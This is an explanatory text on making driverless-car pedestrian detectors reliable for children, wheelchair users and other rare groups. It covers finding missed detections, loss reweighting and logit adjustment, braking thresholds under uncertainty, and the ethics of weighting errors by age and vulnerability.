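When recordings contain too few people from a group, a developer can stage scenes with consenting volunteers. Staging suits situations that are rare even within the group, such as crossing backwards in a wheelchair at night, which the team can record on a closed road. However, staged scenes lack variety. A detector trained on ten thousand images of one volunteer in one car park may learn to recognise the car park, so the people and places in the test set should differ from those in training.

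Simulation can show situations too dangerous to stage, and it lets a developer change one thing at a time, such as a pedestrian's height. Image generators can add variety in clothing and background. But generated people differ from real ones in ways that may affect a detector even when a person can't see them. A detector can get better at finding generated wheelchair users and still miss as many real ones, so a developer has to measure the benefit on images of real people. For a fair comparison, the developer would train one detector with the generated images and another with the same number of additional ordinary images.

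Ordinary dashcam videos show real places and events, and they cover far more cities than a test fleet does. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned 4,375 such videos of US roadworks into 4,244 simulated scenes from 17 cities. Their program matches each video with street photographs taken at known locations, which supply the true scale, and then places the objects in 3D. In a trial on nuScenes data, it reconstructed 100% of the scenes with the photographs but only 43% without them. The simulated scenes include cones, temporary signs and other small objects that are rare in driving datasets.

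After training on these scenes, a planning model predicted paths with 65% smaller sideways errors. The recovered distances also made images rendered from new viewpoints up to 19% more realistic on one measure. Neither result shows that a detector would miss fewer road workers. The benchmark also includes a test in which a simulated car drives through the scenes, but the software is given everyone's position, so the test can't measure whether it would detect them. Developers could use the same method to collect scenes with wheelchair users, though people in a stranger's dashcam video have not consented to this.

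### A missed child leaves no error

Slice discovery needs labels to identify a model's errors. If a detector misses a child in an unlabelled recording, its output is the same as for an empty road. Measuring disagreement between detectors reveals the error only if at least one of them detects her. Density scoring can't reveal it either, because it scores only objects that a detector has found. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistics may also fail to reveal a weakness that has few examples in the test data.

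A second sensor can expose some of these misses. On highway recordings, Yang and colleagues' camera and lidar detector, FOMO-3D, had an average precision of 68.7 for people, compared with 58.4 for a lidar-only version. A developer can run such a detector on stored recordings and have a person check each place where the camera and lidar disagree.

The overlap between two sensors also gives a rough estimate of how many people both missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals:

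estimated total = found by camera × found by lidar ÷ found by both

If the camera detector finds 75 wheelchair users, the lidar detector finds 80, and 60 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 75 × 80 ÷ 60 = 100. The two lists contain 95 different people, so both detectors probably missed about five. This estimate assumes that the two detectors miss people independently, but a parked van can block both sensors, so the true number is likely to be higher.

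Developers can also use a detector's later detections to find its earlier misses. If a detector misses a child at 40 metres and finds her at 15, software can follow her backwards through the recording and mark the earlier images as misses. Cao and colleagues already track backwards to recover the early parts of tracks. This check takes little effort, but it works only for people the detector eventually found.

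Someone has to look through the recordings to find people whom every automatic method missed. Random sampling is the fairest way to choose what to review, but it is slow for rare groups. In nuScenes, at most about 1.5% of the labelled moments show a wheelchair. If a detector missed one wheelchair user in five, a reviewer would check about 330 moments for each miss. Each moment has six camera images, and the *SearchAD* annotators needed over a minute per image, so finding one miss would take about 33 hours. A reviewer who looked only for wheelchairs would be faster, and could take more of the sample from places where wheelchair users are common, such as streets near hospitals. A smaller sample from everywhere else would still be needed to catch unexpected cases.

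Incident reports can reveal hazards that developers didn't list in advance. They arrive late, but sometimes before anyone is injured. Waymo's recall over school buses, for example, came after citations but no collisions. A company that also tracks sudden braking, requests for remote help and complaints from pedestrians would have many more warnings than one that waits for crashes.

### A procedure for wheelchair users

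The methods fit together as follows for one group:

1. Pay several wheelchair users to help list situations, including manual and powered chairs, chairs that someone else pushes, and people who move backwards. Write down the error to fear in each one.
2. Search the recordings with a separate text query for each situation. Accept an image if any one detector or search model picks it, and have a person check it.
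3. Add people whom the search would miss, by comparing sensors, tracking backwards and reviewing random samples.
4. Label the person and the chair together as a pedestrian, with a tag for the wheelchair and another for the direction of travel. Record how many different people appear.
5. Before any training, set aside a test set of different people in different places. With 100 people and a miss rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. Report people from step 2 separately from those in step 3, since the first group is probably easier to detect.
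6. Stage scenes for situations with too few examples. Keep their results separate from those for people recorded in ordinary traffic.
7. Compare the miss rate with that for standing pedestrians at the same distance and in similar light. Repeat the test for every new version of the detector, and add a situation to the list whenever an incident report describes one that is missing.

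## Weighting rare categories in training and in decisions

Even after a developer has collected and labelled more images of children or wheelchair users, these groups will usually remain a small part of the training set. The developer can give errors on them more weight during training, or have the car act on weaker evidence when an error could kill someone. Training weights are easy to add but often have less effect than their size suggests. Acting on weaker evidence prevents more misses if the detector's probabilities are accurate, but it also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often.

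### Why the average loss barely registers children

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. A common loss for one example is −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

Suppose a model only has to separate the 2,066 child boxes in nuScenes from the 208,240 adult boxes. If it gives each class a probability of 50% every time, its average loss is 0.69. If it predicts "99% adult, 1% child" for every box, the loss drops by 92%, to about 0.055. It then classifies 99% of the boxes correctly without distinguishing any child from any adult. Learning what children look like can reduce only the remaining 8% of the loss.

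### Repeating examples or weighting them

Resampling changes how often each example appears in training, either by repeating images of children (oversampling) or by leaving out some images of adults (undersampling). Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* that repeating images encourages a model to memorise them, while undersampling discards potentially useful examples. Balancing adults and children in nuScenes by undersampling would discard 99% of the adult boxes.

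Reweighting includes each example once and multiplies its loss by a weight. The simplest weight is the inverse frequency, 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the class. If adult boxes outnumber child boxes 101 to 1, this makes each child box count 101 times as much as an adult box. A milder weight, 1/√n, makes it count about ten times as much.

Cui and colleagues derive another weight from the idea that new examples add less and less, because they increasingly resemble old ones. They assume that each class contains M distinct kinds of example. If the examples so far cover E of them, the next one repeats a known kind with probability E/M. The expected coverage after n examples, which they call the effective number, is then:

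effective number = (1 − βⁿ) ÷ (1 − β), where β = (M − 1) ÷ M

The class-balanced weight is one divided by the effective number. With β = 0, all classes get the same weight, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach inverse frequency. With β = 0.9999, which assumes 10,000 kinds of example per class, the effective number is 10,000 for adults and 1,867 for children, so a child gets 5.4 times the weight of an adult. The table gives the weights for some nuScenes classes relative to an adult.

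| Class | Boxes | 1/n | 1/√n | Class-balanced, β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 23 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Bicycle rack | 2,713 | 77 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Child | 2,066 | 101 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 414 | 20 | 20 |
| Ambulance | 49 | 4,250 | 65 | 205 |

The result depends heavily on β, which developers have to choose by trial and error. A child's weight would be 1.1 with β = 0.999 and 43 with β = 0.99999. The weight also depends on whether each box or each person counts as an example. If people in nuScenes appeared in 20 boxes each on average, there would be about 103 children and 10,400 adults. Applying the formula to people instead of boxes would raise a child's weight from 5.4 to about 63.

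### Focal loss

Focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model currently finds hard:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced focal loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* and found that setting its focusing parameter γ to 2 worked best. An example then counts one hundredth as much as under the ordinary loss if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and more than a quarter as much if that probability is below 0.5.

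Suppose a batch contains 100 adults and one child, and the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each adult but only 0.3 for the child. Under the ordinary loss, the adults contribute 5.1 and the child 1.2, or 19% of the total. Focal loss reduces the adults' contribution to 0.013 and the child's to 0.59, which raises the child's share to 98%.

Lin and colleagues designed focal loss for a different imbalance, between objects and empty background. Some detectors check around 100,000 locations in each image, nearly all of them background, and these easy cases would otherwise dominate training. Focal loss weights examples by how hard they are, regardless of how rare their class is, so a traffic cone that is hard to detect gets as much weight as a child who is equally hard to detect. It can also emphasise boxes that annotators labelled wrongly, since even a good model's predictions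 will often disagree with those labels.

RetinaNet, the detector that Lin and colleagues built around focal loss, still missed children about three times as often as adults in Li and colleagues' test. Focal loss evidently didn't close the gap, though we can't tell from this test whether the gap would have been wider without it.

### Logit adjustment

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Logit adjustment corrects the scores for how common each class is:

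adjusted score = raw score − τ × log(class's share of the training data)

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. The probability that a person is a child depends on how well the image fits a child and on how common children are. With τ = 1, the adjustment removes the effect of frequency. If the original probabilities are accurate, this minimises the balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class.

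For the child and adult boxes in nuScenes, the adjustment multiplies the odds of "child" by 101. It raises a 2% probability that a person is a child to 67%, which changes the label to "child".

Developers can apply the correction to a finished model or build it into the training loss. If they build it into the loss, the model has to score the correct class for a child in the training data 4.6 points higher (the natural logarithm of 101) to get the same loss as before. Menon and colleagues prefer this to multiplying the loss by a weight because it directly requires a wider gap between rare and common classes.

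*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) identifies a weakness in the method, which assumes that each class looks the same in training as in use. If the training set contains only a few dozen different children, it is unlikely to cover the range of postures and clothes on real streets, and correcting for frequency cannot supply the missing ones.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with a maximum:

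choose the model that minimises the largest of the groups' average losses

If children have the highest loss, training concentrates on them until another group's loss is higher. The developer has to tag the groups in the training data, but the trained model works without the tags. A developer could therefore train a detector with a single "pedestrian" class this way, with children, adults and wheelchair users as the groups.

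The groups need to be chosen carefully. If one group consists of people almost entirely hidden behind vans, its loss may stay high no matter how the model is trained, and training would keep concentrating on errors it can't fix.

### Rarity and severity need separate weights

Inverse frequency treats road debris and wheelchair users alike if they have the same number of boxes. In the table above, it gives a bicycle rack three quarters of a child's weight and an ambulance 42 times a child's weight. A developer who wants the weights to reflect harm has to add a severity weight:

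total weight = frequency weight × severity weight

If the training data match the streets where the car will drive, minimising expected harm calls for severity weights alone, because expected harm already includes the number of encounters. A frequency weight is appropriate if the data contain a smaller share of children than the car will meet. Suppose children are 1% of people in the recordings but 5% on the car's routes. Each group's frequency weight should be its share on the routes divided by its share in the data, which is 5 for children and about 0.96 for adults. Before severity is considered, a child should then count about 5.2 times as much as an adult, far less than under inverse-frequency weighting.

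A developer might still choose larger frequency weights to give every group similar protection, or because they improve learning. But the moral case for equal protection doesn't depend on how many boxes an annotator drew, and experiments are needed to test whether the weights improve learning.

A single severity weight per class is also crude, because it raises the penalty for labelling a child "adult" along with the penalty for missing her, though a miss is usually worse. A table that sets a separate penalty for each kind of error would be more precise.

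### Why weights fade

A large network can fit every example in its training set. If it assigns a probability of 99.99% to the correct class for each child in that set, the loss per child is about 0.0001, and a weight of 101 raises it only to about 0.01. Further changes to the network can then barely reduce the loss, even if the network still fails on children it hasn't seen.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to separate cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the networks called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship between the two.

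They also found that networks with different weights agreed 82% of the time, about as often as networks with the same weights and different random starting points (78%). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the chance variation.

One theoretical explanation comes from simple linear models. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, training gradually moves the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its final position depends on where those examples lie, which multiplying their loss doesn't change. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a mathematical account that covers deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

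In Byrd and Lipton's test, the most extreme weights took over 100 training passes to lose their effect on the language model BERT, which developers usually train on a new task for three or four. A detector that stops training early, or can't fit all its examples, may still respond to weighting. In the skin-tone study described earlier, tripling the weight of darker-skinned people raised the detector's AP for them.

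### Regularisation, balancing and the last layer

Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One form, the L2 penalty, penalises large parameter values. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of weights, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The effect of a weight of 101 therefore depends on the strength of the L2 penalty, a setting that seems unrelated.

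Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained networks to tell blond hair from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, divided into four groups by hair colour and sex. Only 1,387 of the photographs showed blond men.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
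| Ordinary, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both methods got at least 99.9% of every group right in training, so the worst group's 41.1% accuracy on new photographs shows how much the networks had memorised. Regularisation alone lowered the worst group's accuracy. Combined with group DRO, it more than doubled that accuracy but lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

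This is the most encouraging result for training methods, but it may not carry over to children in street images. The smallest group had over a thousand photographs, and the networks could also learn what blond hair and men look like from many other pictures. By contrast, the wheelchair boxes in nuScenes could all come from 13 people.

Undersampling also had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. When they removed many of the cats or dogs, the networks' predictions shifted towards the remaining majority class, and weighting did not shift them back. Unlike weighting, removing examples changes where the decision boundary can go. Byrd and Lipton therefore suggest undersampling as an alternative for large datasets. A developer with millions of images of adults can spare some, but discarding them adds no examples of the rare group.

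Another approach is to train the network normally and then retrain only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The earlier layers can learn general features from all the data, and the last layer has too few adjustable numbers to memorise much. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that this is enough to stop a model relying on misleading cues. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the group on which the model performs worst, but that the model may still rely on misleading cues, like the chest drains in the collapsed-lung images. Retraining the last layer also can't add features that the earlier layers haven't learned.

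### Recent comparisons, and the cost to common classes

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, compared several weights on CIFAR-100, the photographs also used in the hidden-stratification tests. They removed training images until the largest class had 50, 100 or 200 times as many as the smallest, and tested on equal numbers of images from every class.

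| Method | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
| Inverse frequency | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Inverse square root | 47.9% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Class-balanced | 48.1% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Focal loss | 48.7% | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 52.6% | 47.9% | 43.1% |

Inverse-frequency weighting helped slightly when the imbalance was mild but did serious damage when it was severe. Adults outnumber children in nuScenes by about 100 to 1, the same ratio as in the middle column. But the smallest class in that column has only five training images, while nuScenes has 2,066 child boxes, so a weight of 101 might do less harm there.

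Wang and colleagues' own method adjusts the weights during training so that each class's weighted loss is about the same. A class with twice the average loss therefore gets only about half the normal weight, whereas group DRO would raise its weight. A second factor raises the weight of classes that appear in few batches. Each part alone improved on unweighted training, and the combination did best.

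In a test on ImageNet-LT, a larger set of photographs with an artificial long tail, they added their weights to GLMC, a 2023 method that generates altered copies of training images. The table also includes SEL, a 2025 method.

| Method | Common classes | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLMC | 70.1% | 52.4% | 30.4% |
| GLMC with SEL | 68.7% | 54.4% | 38.3% |
| GLMC with Wang and colleagues' weights | 67.2% | 55.6% | 38.8% |

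Adding the weights to ordinary training, without GLMC, gave only 8.3% accuracy on rare classes, so most of the 38.8% depends on the rest of the method.

The weights raised accuracy by 8.4 points on rare classes and lowered it by 2.9 points on common ones. That looks worthwhile when every class counts equally, but a street has far more adults than children. If the same changes applied to 9,900 adults and 100 children, the model would get about 8 more children right and 287 more adults wrong. This might be acceptable if the model mistook the adults for children, since the car would only drive more cautiously, but it would be very bad if the model failed to detect them.

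Correcting for rarity twice reduces accuracy on common classes more than correcting once. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested resampling and logit adjustment on CIFAR-100 with a 100-to-1 imbalance between the most common and rarest classes, combining each with the paper's own method of generating varied images. With resampling, accuracy was 64.3% on common classes and 18.2% on rare ones. With logit adjustment, it was 62.4% and 26.1%. Using both raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but cut accuracy on common ones to 48.7%.

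All these figures come from models that classify whole images. The evidence for 3D detectors is thinner and less favourable. Ma and colleagues discuss a method that repeats lidar scans containing rare classes and pastes rare objects into other scans. It helped with moderately rare classes such as bicycles, but gave no significant improvement for strollers or debris. Yang and colleagues object more generally that rebalancing still relies on the same few examples. The gains from outside training data and web-trained models, described in the section on 3D detection, suggest they are right.

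### When a car should act on a faint detection

Training weights try to change what the model believes. A developer can instead leave the probabilities alone and change what the car does with them. Suppose the detector gives a probability p that a person is in the car's path. Let C_false be the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a person. If braking would prevent the collision, the expected costs are:

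braking: (1 − p) × C_false

not braking: p × C_miss

Braking has the lower expected cost when:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. An ordinary threshold of 50% would be right only if the two errors were equally bad.

The threshold determines how many false stops the car accepts to avoid hitting one person, up to 99 at a threshold of 1% and up to 999 at 0.1%. The total number of false stops depends on how many faint detections there are. In this invented example, a detector reports 11,200 possible people in the car's path, of whom 200 are real.

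| Probability | Detections | Real people | False alarms | Brake if ratio is 99? | Brake if ratio is 999? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 | No | Yes |

If missing a person is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false stop, the car brakes for 150 of the 200 people and makes 1,050 false stops. With a ratio of 999, it brakes for all 200 but makes 11,000 false stops. Braking for the other 50 people adds 199 false stops per person, which is worthwhile at a ratio of 999 but not at 99.

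No carmaker could sell a car that stopped for nothing so often, but delaying every hard stop, as Uber did, is dangerous too. It is more sensible to match the action to the strength of the evidence. If needlessly easing off the accelerator has a harm of 1, a needless emergency stop has a harm of 50, and hitting someone has a harm of 999, the formula gives thresholds of 0.1% for easing off and about 5% for an emergency stop. The lower threshold is only approximate because easing off doesn't prevent every collision, but easing off does give the car time to check again and shortens its stopping distance.

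### The probabilities have to be right

The rule assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the objects given a 1% probability of being a person are people. Menon and colleagues note that neural networks' probabilities are often uncalibrated. Ma and colleagues say that even their calibrated scores are not meant to be true probabilities, so a developer can't put them directly into the formula.

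Training weights can also distort the model's probabilities. If a developer weights children 101 times as much as adults and training fully minimises the weighted loss, the model assigns a probability of about 50% to a person who has a 1% chance of being a child. If the car slows down whenever the model's probability exceeds 1%, it slows down when the true chance is only about 0.01%, because the developer has counted the extra concern for children twice, in the weights and in the threshold. In theory, dividing the odds by 101 would correct the distortion. But the effect of the weights fades during training by an amount the developer can't know in advance, so the developer has to check the probabilities on data with a realistic mix of people.

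Using logit adjustment involves a similar implicit judgment about how bad each error is. The method labels someone a child when the probability that they are one exceeds about 1%, which is the right threshold if mistaking a child for an adult is 101 times as bad as the reverse. That ratio comes from the number of adult and child boxes in the training data, not from a moral judgment. If the developer collected ten times as many pictures of children, the implied ratio would fall to about 10, although mistaking a child for an adult would be just as harmful.

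Checking very low probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 objects that the detector gives a 0.1% probability of being a person, a developer would expect ten people, give or take about six. Good calibration over all pedestrians can also hide poor calibration for children. If the detector gives children lower probabilities than equally visible adults, the car will fail to brake for some children when it should.

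### Acting without knowing someone's age

Giving more weight to failing to brake for a child is of little use if the car must first recognise the person as a child, which the best 3D detector described earlier almost never does beyond 30 metres. The car can still account for the chance that the person is a child. Suppose failing to brake is 99 times as bad as a false stop for an adult and 999 times as bad for a child, and the person ahead has a 5% chance of being a child. Failing to brake is then, on average, 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 999 = 144 times as bad as a false stop, so the car should brake when the probability that someone is ahead exceeds about 0.7%.

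Averaging is the best policy if the 5% estimate is accurate. If developers don't trust the estimate, they can have the car treat a person it can't confidently classify as the most vulnerable person she could plausibly be. The car would then use the 0.1% threshold for children unless it had good evidence that she was an adult.

"Plausibly" needs a probability cut-off, and an obvious choice such as 1% would be too high. About 1% of the people in nuScenes are children, so a distant figure has roughly a 1% chance of being a child when the detector has no other information about it. A cut-off slightly above that would class all such figures as adults. The cut-off has to be lower than the share of children on the street, so that the detector treats a figure as a possible child unless there is evidence against it, such as a measured height of 1.8 metres.

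A person's age matters less for emergency braking than for the car's speed before anyone enters the road. A detection with a probability of 50% is far above the braking thresholds for both children and adults, so the car brakes in either case. If the car treated everyone of uncertain age as a child when choosing its speed, it would slow down near many adults. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds about five seconds per 100 metres.

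The same principle applies to other uncertain labels. Uber's software, for example, could have allowed for the possibility that an object classed as "other" was a person crossing the road. A car could plan for someone in a wheelchair to move either forwards or backwards until it had observed which way she was going.

None of these rules helps if the detector draws no box, so a car should also slow down where people may be hidden, such as beside parked cars outside a school at closing time.

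## How much a grave error should count

The last section's example treated failing to brake for a child as about ten times as bad as failing to brake for an adult. That ratio has to come from moral argument rather than data, and the usual reasons for giving some people extra weight lead to different ratios and often apply to different people.

### Five grounds for extra weight

The same impact injures some people more than others. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a 70-year-old struck at 25 mph has about the same average risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old struck at 35 mph, an impact with nearly twice the energy. That is a strong reason to give extra weight to errors involving old people. For children, the risk depends more on the vehicle, since a high bonnet that hits an adult's hips can hit a young child's head.

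A child who dies also loses more years of life than an adult. Suppose an 8-year-old can expect 75 more years, a 40-year-old 43 and an 80-year-old 9. If deaths are weighted by years lost, the child's is about 1.7 times as bad as the 40-year-old's, and the 80-year-old's is about a fifth as bad as the 40-year-old's. This weighting also gives less weight to anyone whose illness or disability shortens life, which many people would find repugnant. Another version of the argument is that everyone is owed a fair share of life and the young have had the least. This version doesn't give less weight to people who are ill, but it still gives the 80-year-old the least weight of the three.

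Children misjudge the speed of cars, and a wheelchair user can't jump back onto the kerb, so an error is more likely to lead to a collision. The expected-harm formula includes that likelihood separately from severity. A developer who measures it properly and then raises the severity weight for the same reason has counted it twice. There may still be a case for a higher weight, because many people think we owe more care to those who can't look after themselves, however likely a collision is.

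Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car and gain from the trip, while pedestrians are exposed to the risk without being asked. This is a good reason to count a missed pedestrian much more heavily than a false stop that only annoys the passengers. But it applies to every pedestrian, so it gives little reason to count a missed child more heavily than a missed adult. Road workers are an awkward case because they accepted a job near traffic but didn't really agree to detectors that have trouble detecting people in reflective jackets.

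The argument from existing disadvantage applies most clearly to wheelchair users, because a detector that overlooks them is one more system built without them in mind. But that disadvantage doesn't make a broken leg worse. The argument seems to better support detecting wheelchair users as reliably as everyone else than giving them a higher severity weight than other pedestrians.

| Ground | Child | Person aged 80 | Wheelchair user | Road worker |
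|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse injury from the same impact | Depends on the vehicle | Yes | Depends on the person | No |
| More years of life lost | Yes | Counts against | May count against | No |
| Less able to avoid the car | Yes | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Never agreed to the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Existing disadvantage | Not as such | Sometimes | Yes | Not as such |

The conflict is clearest for old people, because their frailty is a reason to count them for more and their fewer remaining life-years are a reason to count them for less. A developer who says only that "vulnerable" people count for more has therefore not said whether an 80-year-old counts for more or less than a 40-year-old. For children, life-years alone justify a weight less than twice an adult's. A weight ten times an adult's would need a special duty towards children, which many people accept but nobody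 has a good way to quantify.

### Four rules and one set of error rates

Suppose a developer can choose among four detectors for streets with 9,000 adults and 1,000 children, and every miss does the same harm. All the numbers are invented.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% (180) | 12% (120) | 300 |
| B | 3% (270) | 8% (80) | 350 |
| C | 5% (450) | 7% (70) | 520 |
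| D | 9% (810) | 9% (90) | 900 |

A developer who wants the least total harm picks A, and one who insists on equal error rates picks D. One who wants the worst-off group to be as well off as possible picks C, because its highest miss rate for any group, 7%, is the lowest among the options. Philosophers call this last rule maximin and associate it with John Rawls.

Priority to the worse off, a view that Derek Parfit made prominent, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are doing badly without ignoring everyone else. Suppose a miss counts three times in whichever group has the higher miss rate, and in both groups if their rates are equal. A then scores 540, B 510, C 660 and D 2,700, so B is best because it has the lowest score. With a weight below 2.25, A is best, as it is under least total harm. B is best between 2.25 and 18, and C is best above 18. The rule approaches maximin as the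 weight increases without limit.

B misses 40 fewer children than A but 90 more adults. C misses 10 fewer children than B but 180 more adults. Many people would accept moving from A to B, but moving from B to C is hard to justify to the adults, so priority with a moderate weight looks like the most plausible of the four rules.

A severity weight of three for children would also select B. This weight reflects how bad the injury is, so it still applies after the gap closes, whereas a priority weight stops favouring children at that point. A developer may have grounds for using both. The two weights then multiply, so a weight of two for each would be enough to select B.

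### The levelling-down objection

Detector D has equal error rates for adults and children, but it misses more of both than either B or C. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common fairness methods routinely level down.

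Their example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses future cases at a higher rate among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to unnecessary scans. At some point, reclassifying more of them would reduce accuracy too much, and part of the gap remains. The developer can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The two rates then match, but more white patients have undetected cancer and no Black patient is better off.

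This can happen without anyone intending it. A method that must equalise two rates while keeping accuracy high will change the lowest-confidence predictions, since changing those reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain such predictions. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, the methods, one of which was a form of reweighting, reached parity by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They also cite an analysis of image models in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering average recall for every group. Developers who report only the size of the gap would not notice that rates had fallen.

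Most defenders of equality also value other things, so they can say that D is better than B in one respect but worse overall. They can therefore keep equality as an ideal, but this gives no reason to use D in a car.

A more practical reply is that levelling down can bring later benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an Oregon county that stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. Supporters of those couples saw this as solidarity. A developer might likewise worsen a detector's performance on adults to force the company to fix its performance on children. This seems a poor tactic for cars, because refusing to release the detector would put the same pressure on the company without endangering anyone.

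The objection doesn't apply to moving from A to B, where the adults' loss brings a gain for children. It also doesn't apply to measuring gaps, which Mittelstadt and colleagues consider a useful warning that a system may be harming someone.

Their alternative is a minimum standard for every group, which for a detector means a maximum miss rate. A limit of 10% excludes A, and B then has the fewest misses among the rest. A limit of 7.5% leaves only C. A limit of 5% excludes all four, whereas each of the other rules always selects a detector. That makes a limit especially useful to a regulator, who has to decide whether any of the detectors is good enough. Somebody still has to choose the figure, and Mittelstadt and colleagues insist that the choice must not be based on mathematical convenience.

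They meet the standard by giving each group its own decision threshold, which a car can do only if it can tell which group the person ahead belongs to.

### Seeing everyone and choosing whom to hit

All four rules concern how well a car detects people, not whom it should hit when it detects two people and can't avoid both. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of fourteen experts appointed by the transport minister, addressed the second question. According to iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission's rule is that a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. But the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, according to Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive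 us*.

Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, put the point more broadly in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he said self-driving cars should not make decisions based on a person's characteristics. Taken literally, this would forbid a car to slow down because the people on the pavement are children. The rule itself covers only unavoidable accidents, so it does not forbid slowing down early to avoid one.

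Unequal treatment of this kind can even be necessary for equal protection. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert report for the European Commission, recommends that driverless cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, where those users would otherwise be less protected than others. It argues against expecting vulnerable people to adapt to the cars.

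Brandão's claim that many ethical theories would protect children more than others rests on a book about rationing health care. Rationing is closer to the German question, because giving a bed to one patient denies it to another. Detection usually doesn't require this trade-off, since a sharper camera or better training data can help the car see a child without making anyone else harder to detect.

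### Does weighting children in training break the German rule?

A training weight can move risk from one group to another, even though it takes effect long before any accident and doesn't compare two people in front of a car. In the example based on Wang and colleagues' results, weighting rare classes got 8 more children right and 287 more adults wrong. If those errors meant that people went undetected, a critic could fairly say that the developer had still distinguished by age, just earlier and without knowing who the victims would be.

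The extra protection society already gives children offers some support for counting errors on them more heavily, but less than it first appears. A lower speed limit outside a school protects children, and few people think it insults adults. Everyone has also been a child, so over a whole life each person gets a turn at the extra protection. But a lower speed limit only delays adults a little, whereas a badly chosen training weight could lead to their deaths.

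A better test is how the weight affects miss rates. As long as children's miss rate is higher than adults', a weight that lowers it corrects a disadvantage. Once the rates are equal, any further weight that makes the detector miss more adults is a preference for the young, and has to be justified on the contested grounds set out above. The miss rates of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested are far from equal.

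The effect of a weight also depends on where the software uses it. Suppose the planning software assigns a penalty of 999 to hitting a child and 99 to hitting an adult. The higher penalty makes the car more cautious near children when the software decides whether to brake, but the same penalty steers the car into the adult when the software decides which way to swerve, which the commission ruled out. A developer can use severity weights for training, speed and braking, and still assign everyone the same penalty whenever the software compares two people in danger.

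### What the Moral Machine survey can settle

The best-known evidence on public opinion concerns swerving. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions by website visitors, who chose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Sparing the young over the old was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing people over animals and more lives over fewer. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. The researchers noted that it conflicts with the German rule.

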